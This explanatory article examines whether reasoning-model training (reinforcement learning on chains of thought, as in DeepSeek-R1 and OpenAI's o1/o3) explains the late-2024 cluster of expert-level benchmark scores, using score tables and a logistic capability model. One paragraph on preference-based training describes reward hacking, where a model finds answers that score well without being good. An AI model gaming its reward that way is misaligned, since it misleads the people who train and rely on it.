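# Did reasoning-model training cause the cluster of expert-level AI test scores in late 2024?

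## How reasoning models are trained, and the competing explanations

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It is a type of neural network, so its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Researchers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Many of the harder benchmarks also have a human expert score, obtained by giving the same questions to specialists. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, recruited people with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists do not all get the same mark, so the human expert score is one point in an expert range, the band of scores that specialists get. A crossing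 is the first time a model's score on a test passes the human expert score used for it. This is a narrow achievement, and OpenAI warned that its own crossing on GPQA Diamond did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects.

Between September 2024 and early 2025, AI models first reached expert-level scores on several hard tests. Many of these results came from OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were trained with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. The new training may explain the cluster. However, language models had already been improving for years, and steady improvement could also carry a model past several tests in quick succession if the tests are about equally hard.

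### From text prediction to reasoning

Every model discussed here starts with pretraining, usually the largest training stage, in which a network learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers usually fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example questions with good answers, which it learns to imitate. Reasoning-model training then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely.

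OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1 to reason. The fullest public account of this kind of training is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it is probably a fair guide to o1 as well. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei judged that R1 essentially replicates what OpenAI did with o1, though he runs Anthropic, a competitor of both companies, and was judging both models from outside.

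R1-Zero, the simpler of DeepSeek's two models, shows the core of the method best because it skipped the fine-tuning on examples. In each training step, the software draws 32 questions and the current model writes 16 answers to each, with enough randomness that the chains of thought differ. A program then checks all 512 answers and rewards the correct ones. For mathematics problems, it compares the final result, which the model must give in a set format, with the known solution, and for programming problems it runs the code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight goes to answers that keep the reasoning between designated markers, apart from the final answer, but the training does not grade the content of the reasoning.

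The marks then become a comparison within each group of 16. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving the format reward aside), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

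The update changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. To keep training stable, the method limits how far one update can shift an answer's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. The process then repeats with new questions and the updated model. DeepSeek ran it for 10,400 steps, sampling about 5.3 million answers. The answers got steadily longer during training, reaching thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), although DeepSeek did not reward length. They also included more checking of earlier steps and more switching between approaches. When DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run, both answer length and performance jumped.

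R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the model DeepSeek meant people to use, the company first fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples and then ran the reinforcement learning. The resulting model generated many answers, and DeepSeek used the good ones for further fine-tuning, along with examples of ordinary non-reasoning tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, puts the combined set at around 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning also covered general helpfulness and safety.

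Prompting a model to "think step by step" is an older technique than reasoning-model training. It also produces a chain of thought, and often a better answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model writes whatever kind of reasoning its earlier training made likely. Reasoning-model training changes the weights, and with them which chains of thought are likely. Fine-tuning on reasoning written by people changes the weights too, but the *DeepSeek-R1* paper argues that imitation limits a model to the quality of its examples, while a reward for correct answers lets it find approaches no person demonstrated.

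Developers had already been using reinforcement learning on language models since about 2022, to make chatbots helpful and polite. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as the reward. Reasoning models usually get some of this training too. But the predictions are only estimates, and a model trained on them for a long time finds answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. In R1's last round of training, DeepSeek used preference rewards (with another model standing in for the human judges) for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. A program that checks a math answer against the known one is much harder to exploit, and R1-Zero could train on such checks for its whole run.

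The techniques behind reasoning models had been around for a while. In 2022, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) had a model write out reasoning for problems with known answers, kept the attempts that reached the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the cycle. Work on process supervision, including a 2023 study at OpenAI, rewarded the individual steps of a solution instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek decided against such step-level rewards for reasoning tasks.

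Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, pointed out in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that mathematics and programming are natural targets for reinforcement learning because answers are easy to verify automatically. Most benchmarks also use questions with checkable answers, because someone has to mark them. The tests available for detecting a jump therefore consist disproportionately of the tasks that suit this training best.

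### The releases

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a series of models trained to spend more time working through a problem before responding. OpenAI released the full o1 in December, at the start of a twelve-part series of announcements. Developers got access on 17 December, which is the release date in Epoch AI's table of models. OpenAI ended the series on 20 December with a preview of o3 (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*). DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI released o3 itself, together with the smaller o4-mini, on 16 April 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent*).

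OpenAI announced o3 with striking scores in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. This gap can mislead anyone who plots these models against time, because a graph that dates o3 by its announcement rises more steeply than one that uses its release date.

The division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also imprecise. GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) count as non-reasoning because OpenAI did not release them with the new training as their main feature. But models classed as non-reasoning can still be influenced by that training. Amodei describes DeepSeek-V3, the model under R1, as a pure pretrained model, apart from perhaps a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an early version of R1. The non-reasoning version of Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did well enough on a mathematics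 contest that Epoch AI suspected the same of it. Comparisons that treat such models as unaffected by the new method will tend to understate its effect.

### Four explanations and the graphs they predict

To compare explanations one needs a scale on which progress before 2024 looks roughly like a straight line. Percentages on a single test will not do, since they flatten out near 0 and near 100. Two scales come up repeatedly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score per model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time; researchers plot its logarithm. Write $y$ for the best score so far on such a scale, $t$ for the date and $t_0$ for September 2024. Then

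$$y(t) = \begin{cases} a + bt & \text{before } t_0 \\ a + bt + J + c\,(t - t_0) & \text{from } t_0 \text{ on} \end{cases}$$

where $b$ is the old pace, $J$ a sudden lift and $c$ any extra pace. All four explanations expect the same straight line before September 2024. They part company afterwards.

| Explanation | At September 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth scaling | No change ($J = 0$) | The old line continues ($c = 0$) |
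| One-time jump | A step up ($J > 0$) | The old pace, on a higher parallel line ($c = 0$) |
| Lasting faster trend | A bend, with or without a step | A steeper line that stays steep ($c > 0$) |
| Temporary faster trend | A bend, with or without a step | A steeper line that later bends back to the old pace, at a higher level |

Reasoning-model training could have helped even if scaling was smooth. Amodei describes a steady flow of improvements that each act as a multiplier on training compute (the amount of computation spent on training). Improvements of about 1.2× are frequent, 2× ones come sometimes, and ones of about 10× come once in a while. He guessed that the total was about 4× a year. On the smooth-scaling view, the new training was one more such improvement, and the trend before 2024 already included others like it. The cluster is then due more to the tests' similar difficulty than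 to the training method. More clusters will appear wherever several tests are similarly difficult, and anyone can estimate their dates by extending the trend line.

Under the one-time-jump explanation, the new training improved models too much at once to be part of the steady trend. Epoch AI estimated its compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more pretraining compute would have given the same improvement, at very roughly 10× on a few mathematics and science tests. Another Epoch AI estimate is that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4× a year, so a tenfold gain would be worth some twenty months of that growth at once. Models would then reach the expert range at about the same time on several tests where they would otherwise have reached it at different points in those twenty months. This explanation gives no reason to expect another jump from the same training.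 Another jump would need a new method with a comparable effect, and the trend line can't be used to predict when someone will find one.

Reasoning-model training may have caused a lasting increase in the pace of progress by giving developers new ways to use compute. Besides pretraining, they can now scale reinforcement learning and test-time compute, the computation used while answering, through longer chains of thought or many sampled answers. A newer method may also have more easy improvements left than an older one. If this explanation is right, the crossings of late 2024 were the first of a more closely spaced series, and later ones need no further invention. The gap between reasoning models and models without the training should also keep widening, whereas after a one-time jump it would stay constant. Epoch AI's fitted lines for the ECI show a widening gap, rising 14 points a year for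 reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones.

The case for a temporary faster trend rests on how little developers had spent on the new stage. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that the field was at a "crossover point" where the new method was still early on its scaling curve. OpenAI indicated that o3 had used ten times the training compute of o1, almost certainly counting only the reasoning training, and o3 came out four months after o1. That rate would produce a thousandfold increase in a year. It cannot continue for long, because the reinforcement learning would soon use as much compute as the rest of training. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations and that the largest training runs of the time took more than 10²⁶, a difference of a little over two tenfold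 increases. Once developers close that gap, compute for the new stage can grow only as fast as total compute, and progress may slow too. Models would keep the abilities they had gained, but a repeat of the faster trend would require another stage of training that is effective and still uses little compute.

A lasting speedup in the trend looks the same as a temporary one until the temporary one slows again. A speedup that lasted only a few months would look like a one-time jump, especially because new models appear at irregular intervals and each score has some error. The explanations can also combine. One of the curves that Epoch AI fitted in its 2026 report gives reasoning models a separate straight line, which can start higher and rise faster than the line for other models.

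### A new method can improve smoothly

In his essay, Amodei describes paradigm shifts and smooth scaling, which people often treat as competing explanations, as separate mechanisms that operate at the same time. More compute gives smoothly better results along a curve, and every so often developers find a new kind of training with its own curve. OpenAI's accounts fit this. It reported that o1 improved smoothly with more reinforcement learning, and when it released o3, it said that reinforcement learning followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as the pretraining of its earlier models. By Epoch AI's reading of an OpenAI chart, the earliest version of o1 had about a ten-thousandth of o3's training compute and scored only around 25% on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. The new method improved gradually inside the company, but the public saw GPT-4o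 and then o1-preview, without the versions in between.

The shape of the graph cannot settle the question of cause by itself. Even if the ECI line ran straight through September 2024, reasoning-model training could still have caused the cluster, provided that older methods were running out and scores would have risen more slowly without it. A long straight trend may consist of one new method after another. If the line instead bent at o1-preview, there would be several possible causes. Epoch AI's report lists several things that changed over the same few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, their models began writing out long reasoning, and they spent more compute on each answer. A bend would show that at least one of these changes mattered, but finding out which takes comparisons between models and experiments that change one thing at a time.

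## Which tests reached expert-level scores between September 2024 and early 2025

Most of the scores in the cluster come from OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, which compared that model with GPT-4o and the full o1. The ARC Prize foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the other famous result, the o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles used to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

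The table lists these results next to the human scores usually used for comparison. Percentages are for one attempt per question unless noted otherwise.

| Test | Human mark | Earlier model below it | First model to reach it | Scores published | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Recruited PhDs, just under 70% | GPT-4o, 50.6% | o1-preview, 73.3%; o1, 77.3% | Sept 2024 | Yes |
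| MMLU | Estimated expert level, 89.8% | GPT-4o, 88.0% | o1-preview, 92.3%; o1, 90.8% | Sept 2024 | Yes |
| MMMU | "Competitive with human experts", no figure | GPT-4o, 69.1% | o1, 78.2% | Sept 2024 | Yes |
| AIME 2024 | Cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad | GPT-4o, 9.3% | o1, 93% using 1,000 samples (74.4% on one attempt) | Sept 2024 | Yes |
| Codeforces | Ratings of human competitors | GPT-4o, 11th percentile | o1-preview, 62nd percentile; o1, 89th | Sept 2024 | Yes |
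| ARC-AGI-1 | Grand-prize threshold, 85% | o1-preview, 18% | o3 preview, 87.5% using 1,024 samples (75.7% using 6) | Dec 2024 | Yes |

Of these tests, only GPQA Diamond and MMLU have a human score meant to represent specialists. AIME is a contest for high-school students, Codeforces ranks a model against the people who enter its programming contests, and the ARC puzzles are easy for ordinary people.

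### Science and general knowledge

The evidence for an expert-level score is strongest on GPQA Diamond. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a report in *Nature* that Human Progress quotes. The full o1 scored a little over seven points higher, a difference of about 15 of the 198 questions. With so few questions, a score in this range has a standard error of about three points, so o1's lead is probably real, but o1-preview's lead of three or four points may not be.

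The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) gives results from Epoch AI's independent runs of the test, in which GPT-4 scored 33%, GPT-4o 49% and o1-preview 70%. In these runs o1-preview only matched the experts, but its lead over GPT-4o was about 21 points, close to the 23 points OpenAI reported.

The result depends more on which human score is used. LabIndex, a directory of AI benchmarks, lists several: 65% for specialists answering questions in their own field, 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognized afterwards, and 81.3% for experts on the Diamond subset. o1 did not reach 81.3%, but later models passed it. Epoch AI measured Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, at about 85%. OpenAI still used a lower expert baseline for GPQA, 70%, when it later announced FrontierScience, a harder science test.

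The gains were also uneven across subjects. From GPT-4o to o1, the physics score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% and the chemistry score from 40.2% to 64.7%, but the biology score rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. In chemistry and biology, o1 still scored below the experts' overall average, so its lead on the whole test depended on physics.

MMLU is a much older test, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of language-model scores, lists GPT-4 at 86.4% in March 2023 and GPT-4o at 88.7% in May 2024, against an estimated expert level of 89.8%. A straight line through those two scores reaches the expert level around December 2024. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, and using the 88.0% that OpenAI gave GPT-4o in the o1 comparison moves the date to about September 2025. Still, reaching the expert level required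 very little improvement from the new training. Google had already claimed 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, a non-reasoning model, in December 2023, by sampling 32 chains of thought for each question, so the o1 models were first only if we count just single-attempt scores. The full o1 also scored slightly lower than o1-preview in OpenAI's table, which would be odd if MMLU measured what the extra training improved.

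MMMU, whose questions combine text with images, is harder to judge. OpenAI said o1, which scored 78.2%, was the first model to be "competitive with human experts" on it. That is a weaker claim than beating them, and OpenAI gave no expert score. OpenAI's table has no MMMU result for o1-preview, so we can't tell how much of the gain over GPT-4o came with o1-preview and how much came with o1.

The MMMU, AIME and Codeforces scores are the developer's own, which is a reason for caution but probably not for much suspicion. Epoch AI later compared eight developers' reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. There are exceptions outside that sample. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take three points, and attributed the gap to differences in how the two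 ran the test. A ten-point gap would be enough to put o1 back below the expert score on GPQA Diamond, but it would barely matter on AIME, where o1 scored 65 points more than GPT-4o.

### Mathematics and programming contests

The largest jump in OpenAI's comparison was on AIME. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on one attempt (the text of the announcement says 12%), o1-preview solved 44.6%, and o1 solved 74.4%. OpenAI also had o1 write 1,000 answers to each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them, which raised its average from 11.1 to 13.9 out of 15. OpenAI used the 13.9 score, not the single-attempt result, to rank o1 among the top 500 students in the United States and above the Olympiad cutoff.

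However, sampling cannot account for most of the rise. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, and o1's from 74.4% to 83.3%. The gap between the models is large with or without this step, but the claim about the cutoff depends on the 1,000 samples.

OpenAI simulated Codeforces programming contests, allowing ten submissions per problem. GPT-4o's rating was better than 11% of human competitors, o1-preview's better than 62% and o1's better than 89%. Codeforces has no single threshold for expert level, so the date when models reached it depends on which competitors they are compared with. o1-preview passed the median competitor in September 2024, but even a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further on programming reached only the 93rd percentile, short of the top few percent.

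OpenAI also entered that specialized version in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, under the same time limit as the contestants and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which placed it at the 49th percentile. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The higher score shows that the model could produce gold-medal solutions but could not reliably identify them.

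### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

Each ARC puzzle gives a few worked examples of a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new case. According to ARC Prize, the best scores by large language models rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

The first reasoning models, in September 2024, raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 less than one might expect from their mathematics scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private puzzles, which are not published, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, scored 14%. On the public puzzles, both scored about 21%, but o1-preview took roughly ten times as long.

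Three months later the o3 preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. In ARC Prize's announcement, François Chollet, who created the test, called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He argued that putting more compute into GPT-4 could not have produced these results, and that intuitions about AI would have to change. In a note he added to the *International AI Safety Report* after it was written, Bengio said that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought such a result out of reach.

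OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not at the time tested a version without that training, so nobody could say how much of the rise from 18% came from practice on the same kind of puzzle. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, so the preview's scores do not apply to any product that people could use.

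The scores also took a lot of computation. In the cheaper setting, the model made six attempts at each puzzle, for an estimated $26 per puzzle. In the expensive one, it made 1,024 attempts, for about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. The o3 preview passed the 85% required for ARC Prize's grand prize only in the expensive setting. The prize also requires an efficient, open-source system, which o3 was not.

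GPT-4o's 5% is also a low starting point. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had scored 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checking them automatically against the worked examples. By December, a large ensemble of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's own competition could score 81% on its private puzzles, though o3 faced a different set, so its score isn't strictly comparable. Still, these results suggest that other methods were already raising scores on ARC-AGI-1 when o3 arrived. No general-purpose language model had scored as high as o3 before, and Chollet's description seems fair on that narrower point.

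### Clinical reasoning

Medical tests appear to be another large addition to the cluster. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave o1-preview several sets of medical cases from earlier studies that had tested both physicians and GPT-4. Physicians marked the answers.

| Clinical test | Physicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
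| Case write-ups with a perfect mark for reasoning | 28 of 80 (attending physicians) | 47 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Choosing the next steps in care, median score | 34% | 42% | 89% |
| Diagnosing six unpublished cases, median score | 74% | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4 was already ahead of the physicians on all three tests. Its lead was large on the unpublished cases, where o1-preview's scores were not significantly better than anyone else's, because six cases are too few to tell. Its lead was small on next steps, the test where o1-preview improved most, scoring 41 points higher than GPT-4 in the researchers' statistical model. The data therefore show a large gain from GPT-4 to o1-preview on at least one kind of clinical task, but almost no case where o1-preview was the first model to outscore physicians. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that o1's improvements over earlier models were not always robust.

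The study's most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. At triage, when doctors have the least information, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two attending physicians. By the time of admission the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 81.6% and the physicians at 78.9% and 69.7%. The two other physicians who marked the answers could rarely tell which came from a machine, so bias for or against the model is unlikely to explain the result.

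This experiment also tested GPT-4o. In the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) wrote that both language models consistently outperformed the humans. The version in *Science* makes that claim only for o1 and drops "superhuman" from its title. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4o had already outperformed these physicians before o1 did. The task was to offer a second opinion from written records. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that such good diagnoses do not mean that deploying the model would improve care.

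*Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* reports a similar pattern. GPT-4 diagnosed 97% of cases correctly and GPT-4o 99%, against 92% for the physicians, though the researchers saw no clear evidence that the models were better. But in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024), which sampled from 10,000 emergency visits, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy in decisions about admission, scans and antibiotics was 8% lower than a resident physician's.

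### Other models and harder tests

Non-reasoning models were also improving quickly during 2024. SWE-bench is a hard, economically relevant test made from real software problems on GitHub. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the top success rate on a high-quality subset of it rose from 22% in April to 45% in August. At that point, OpenAI had not yet released a reasoning model. In October, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, reached 49%, above the 41% the report gives for o1, though scores on this test depend heavily on the software around the model. None of these scores counts as expert-level, because SWE-bench has no standard human score to compare them with.

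The same report describes 77 computer-based tasks, from exploiting simple website vulnerabilities to training machine-learning models. o1 and two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each succeeded on nearly 40% of them, about the same as people given only 30 minutes per task. The time limit partly explains this match, since many of the harder tasks take a person much longer than half an hour. On seven harder tasks from AI research, o1 made some progress on two but did not fully succeed on either.

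AI scores also remained far below expert level on several superficially similar tests. Humanity's Last Exam has more than 3,000 questions across hundreds of subjects, and its creators meant it to show when AI could beat world-class experts in their own fields. According to McKenna (2025), the best score in February 2025 was 26.6%, by OpenAI's deep research agent. Some milestones took much longer. Kaliaperumal lists a perfect score for Claude Opus 5 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2026, based on Anthropic's own marking.

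Even on easier material, the new models made mistakes that a specialist wouldn't. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) gave o1-preview 105 original high-school and college problems that he and Scott Aaronson had given to GPT-4 a year before. He found it much better than GPT-4 but "still considerably short of perfect", with particular trouble in spatial reasoning. Bengio and colleagues cite another test in which adding obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school word problems reduced o1-preview's accuracy by 17.5%.

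### How many crossings there were

All six results in the first table came from OpenAI reasoning models. With the five results where GPT-4 or GPT-4o had already reached the human level included (the three clinical tests, the comparison with emergency physicians and the 77 computer tasks), reasoning models were first on six of eleven. Those five came mostly from models released before September 2024, so they do little to weaken the case for a cluster after that date. But they show that earlier models had already passed experts on some tests.

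OpenAI also chose five of the six tests itself, saying it wanted to highlight the improvement in reasoning over GPT-4o. Other tasks could have given a broader picture. In OpenAI's own trials, people preferred o1-preview's answers by a wide margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some ordinary-language tasks.

On a strict count, at most two of the six tests qualify. A crossing requires a model to beat a score that human experts got, and it seems reasonable to require that it do so with one attempt per question. GPQA Diamond qualifies if the experts' score is 70%. MMLU qualifies if an estimate can stand in for the scores of experts who took the test, but GPT-4o was already within two points of that estimate. The other four lack a specialist score, and on two of them the model reached the human mark only with about a thousand samples.

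The claim that AI passed human experts on many hard tests in late 2024 is weaker than its reputation, but the rise in scores is much better supported. Between GPT-4o in May and o1 in September, AIME scores rose from 9.3% to 74.4% and Codeforces results from the 11th percentile to the 89th, and independent testers found a gain of about 20 points on GPQA Diamond. No plausible correction for sampling or for OpenAI's choice of settings removes gaps of that size. An explanation of the cluster has to account for these gains more than for the number of human scores that happened to fall within them.

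## Measurement theory: how steady progress can produce a cluster

Models can improve at a steady rate for years while their scores on a test stay near zero, then gain most of the marks in a few months. So the rise in AIME scores from GPT-4o to o1 could look like a break with earlier progress even if models did not start improving faster. To tell whether they did, researchers need a formula that relates scores to ability. The formula behind the ECI is simple enough to work through by hand.

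### The formula behind the ECI

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the test's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The steepness $\alpha$ depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability can take a model from answering few of them to answering nearly all, so $\alpha$ is high. A mix of easy and very hard questions gives a low $\alpha$, and the score rises slowly as capability grows.

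Nobody can observe $C$, $D$ or $\alpha$ directly. Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, by finding the values whose predicted scores came closest to the real ones. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but the overlaps make it possible to compare them. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is harder, which helps in estimating the capability of a model with a score on only one of the two. The estimates don't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

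The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It re-estimates everything as results arrive, so the values of older models change slightly. For example, o1 was at about 141 in one edition and 142.7 in the September 2026 edition.

The formula assumes that scores on every test follow an S-curve from 0% to 100% and, more troublingly, that one number can describe a model's capability. The S-curve is only roughly right. Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. But the exact shape probably matters little. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores just as well. With either shape, scores stay flat, climb, and then flatten again.

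### Steady growth and sudden rises

OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME contest, shows the effect on a real test. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-4o scored 6% with an ECI of about 129, and o1 scored 73% with an ECI of about 141. The curve through those two results has $\alpha \approx 0.32$ and $D \approx 137.7$, which gives these scores:

| ECI | 122 | 126 | 130 | 134 | 138 | 142 | 146 |
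|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 2% | 8% | 24% | 52% | 80% | 93% |

Each step in the table is four ECI points, so at a constant pace every step takes the same amount of time. The first step raises the score by a percentage point or two, while the step from 134 to 138 raises it by 28. Anyone watching only the scores would see a long stagnation and then a breakthrough.

If $C$ grows at a steady pace $b$, the score $s$ grows at the rate

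$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\, b\, s\,(1 - s)$$

The score rises fastest per ECI point at 50%, and at 5% it rises less than a fifth as fast. Going from 10% to 90% takes $4.4/\alpha$ ECI points, or about 14 on this test. That would take 2.3 years at 6 points a year, the pace of Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, and about one year at 14 points a year, the pace of its line for reasoning models.

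o1's mathematics scores look dramatic partly because GPT-4o was at the bottom of the steep part of the test's curve. Any model 12 points better would have gained about as much. The formula doesn't predict how long that 12-point improvement should have taken, and the training method could have affected that.

A model reaches an expert score $s^*$ when its capability is

$$C^* = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s^*}{1 - s^*}$$

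On a test as steep as this one, an expert score of 70% is 2.7 points above $D$, and one of 90% is about 7 points above. Crossings on two equally difficult tests can therefore happen at different times if specialists do better on one of them. At a constant pace, the time between two crossings is $(C^*_2 - C^*_1)/b$. Crossings cluster if the pace is high, but also if the expert scores are close together on the ECI scale.

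### How authors and developers choose tests

There is good reason to expect that they do lie close together. A new test is of little use if current models already pass it, so test makers aim beyond the best current model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, and cites Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, who would have them score zero. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues against such advice but reports that benchmark makers often hear it. In *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, Konwinski (2024) put the best score on SWE-bench at 12.5% and the second best at 3.8%.

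Test writers also struggle to write questions far above the level of human experts. As *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out, very hard questions need writers near the limit of human ability in their field, and answers that someone can verify. Tests in science and technology often aim at the level of top human experts, according to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*. The difficulty of a hard test written in 2023 therefore tended to fall between GPT-4's level and that of specialists, a range that later models passed through quickly. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that on nearly all the pre-2025 benchmarks it examined, at least one model family had reached 80%.

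GPQA Diamond and MMMU, both from 2023, fit this account. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 did not score far above guessing. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, reports that early versions of GPT-4 with vision scored 55.7% on MMMU. It puts human experts at around 90%, and by that standard o1's 78.2% was still below expert level.

The other four tests in the cluster have different origins. MMLU dates from 2020 and ARC-AGI-1 from 2019, while AIME and Codeforces are contests for people. But developers also select which tests to report, and OpenAI selected all of these except ARC-AGI-1. Developers have little reason to report a test that their previous model already passed or one that the new model still fails badly, so the tests in an announcement tend to be those on which the new model has just started to do well.

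### The effect of release dates

Crossings would bunch even if expert scores were spread evenly, because the public record changes only when a developer releases a model or publishes its scores. In Epoch AI's data, no model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 from 20 June 2024 until 12 September, when OpenAI released both o1-preview, at 135.8, and o1-mini, at 136.6. Those releases would have crossed any expert score equivalent to between 130 and 136 on the same day, whether OpenAI's models had improved gradually over the summer or all at once.

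The next record was o1's 142.7, in December. The results are even closer together when dated by publication, because OpenAI had published o1's scores in September alongside o1-preview's.

### A worked example

Suppose that three tests have expert scores equivalent to an ECI of 134, 137 and 141. These thresholds are invented, not estimates for real tests. The best model starts at 130 in June 2024, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The table shows approximately when the best model would cross each threshold under three imaginary histories. Capability grows continuously in all three, except for a jump in the third. The table also shows when real models crossed the same thresholds.

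| Expert score equivalent to | 6 points a year | 14.5 points a year | 6 points a year plus one 8-point jump in September 2024 | Real models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | February 2025 | October 2024 | September 2024 | September 2024 (o1-preview, o1-mini) |
| 137 | August 2025 | December 2024 | September 2024 | December 2024 (o1) |
| 141 | April 2026 | March 2025 | December 2024 | December 2024 (o1) |

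If capability rises steadily at 6 points a year, the crossings spread over fourteen months, and few people would call them a cluster. At a steady 14.5 points a year, they fit into about six months without any sudden jump in capability.

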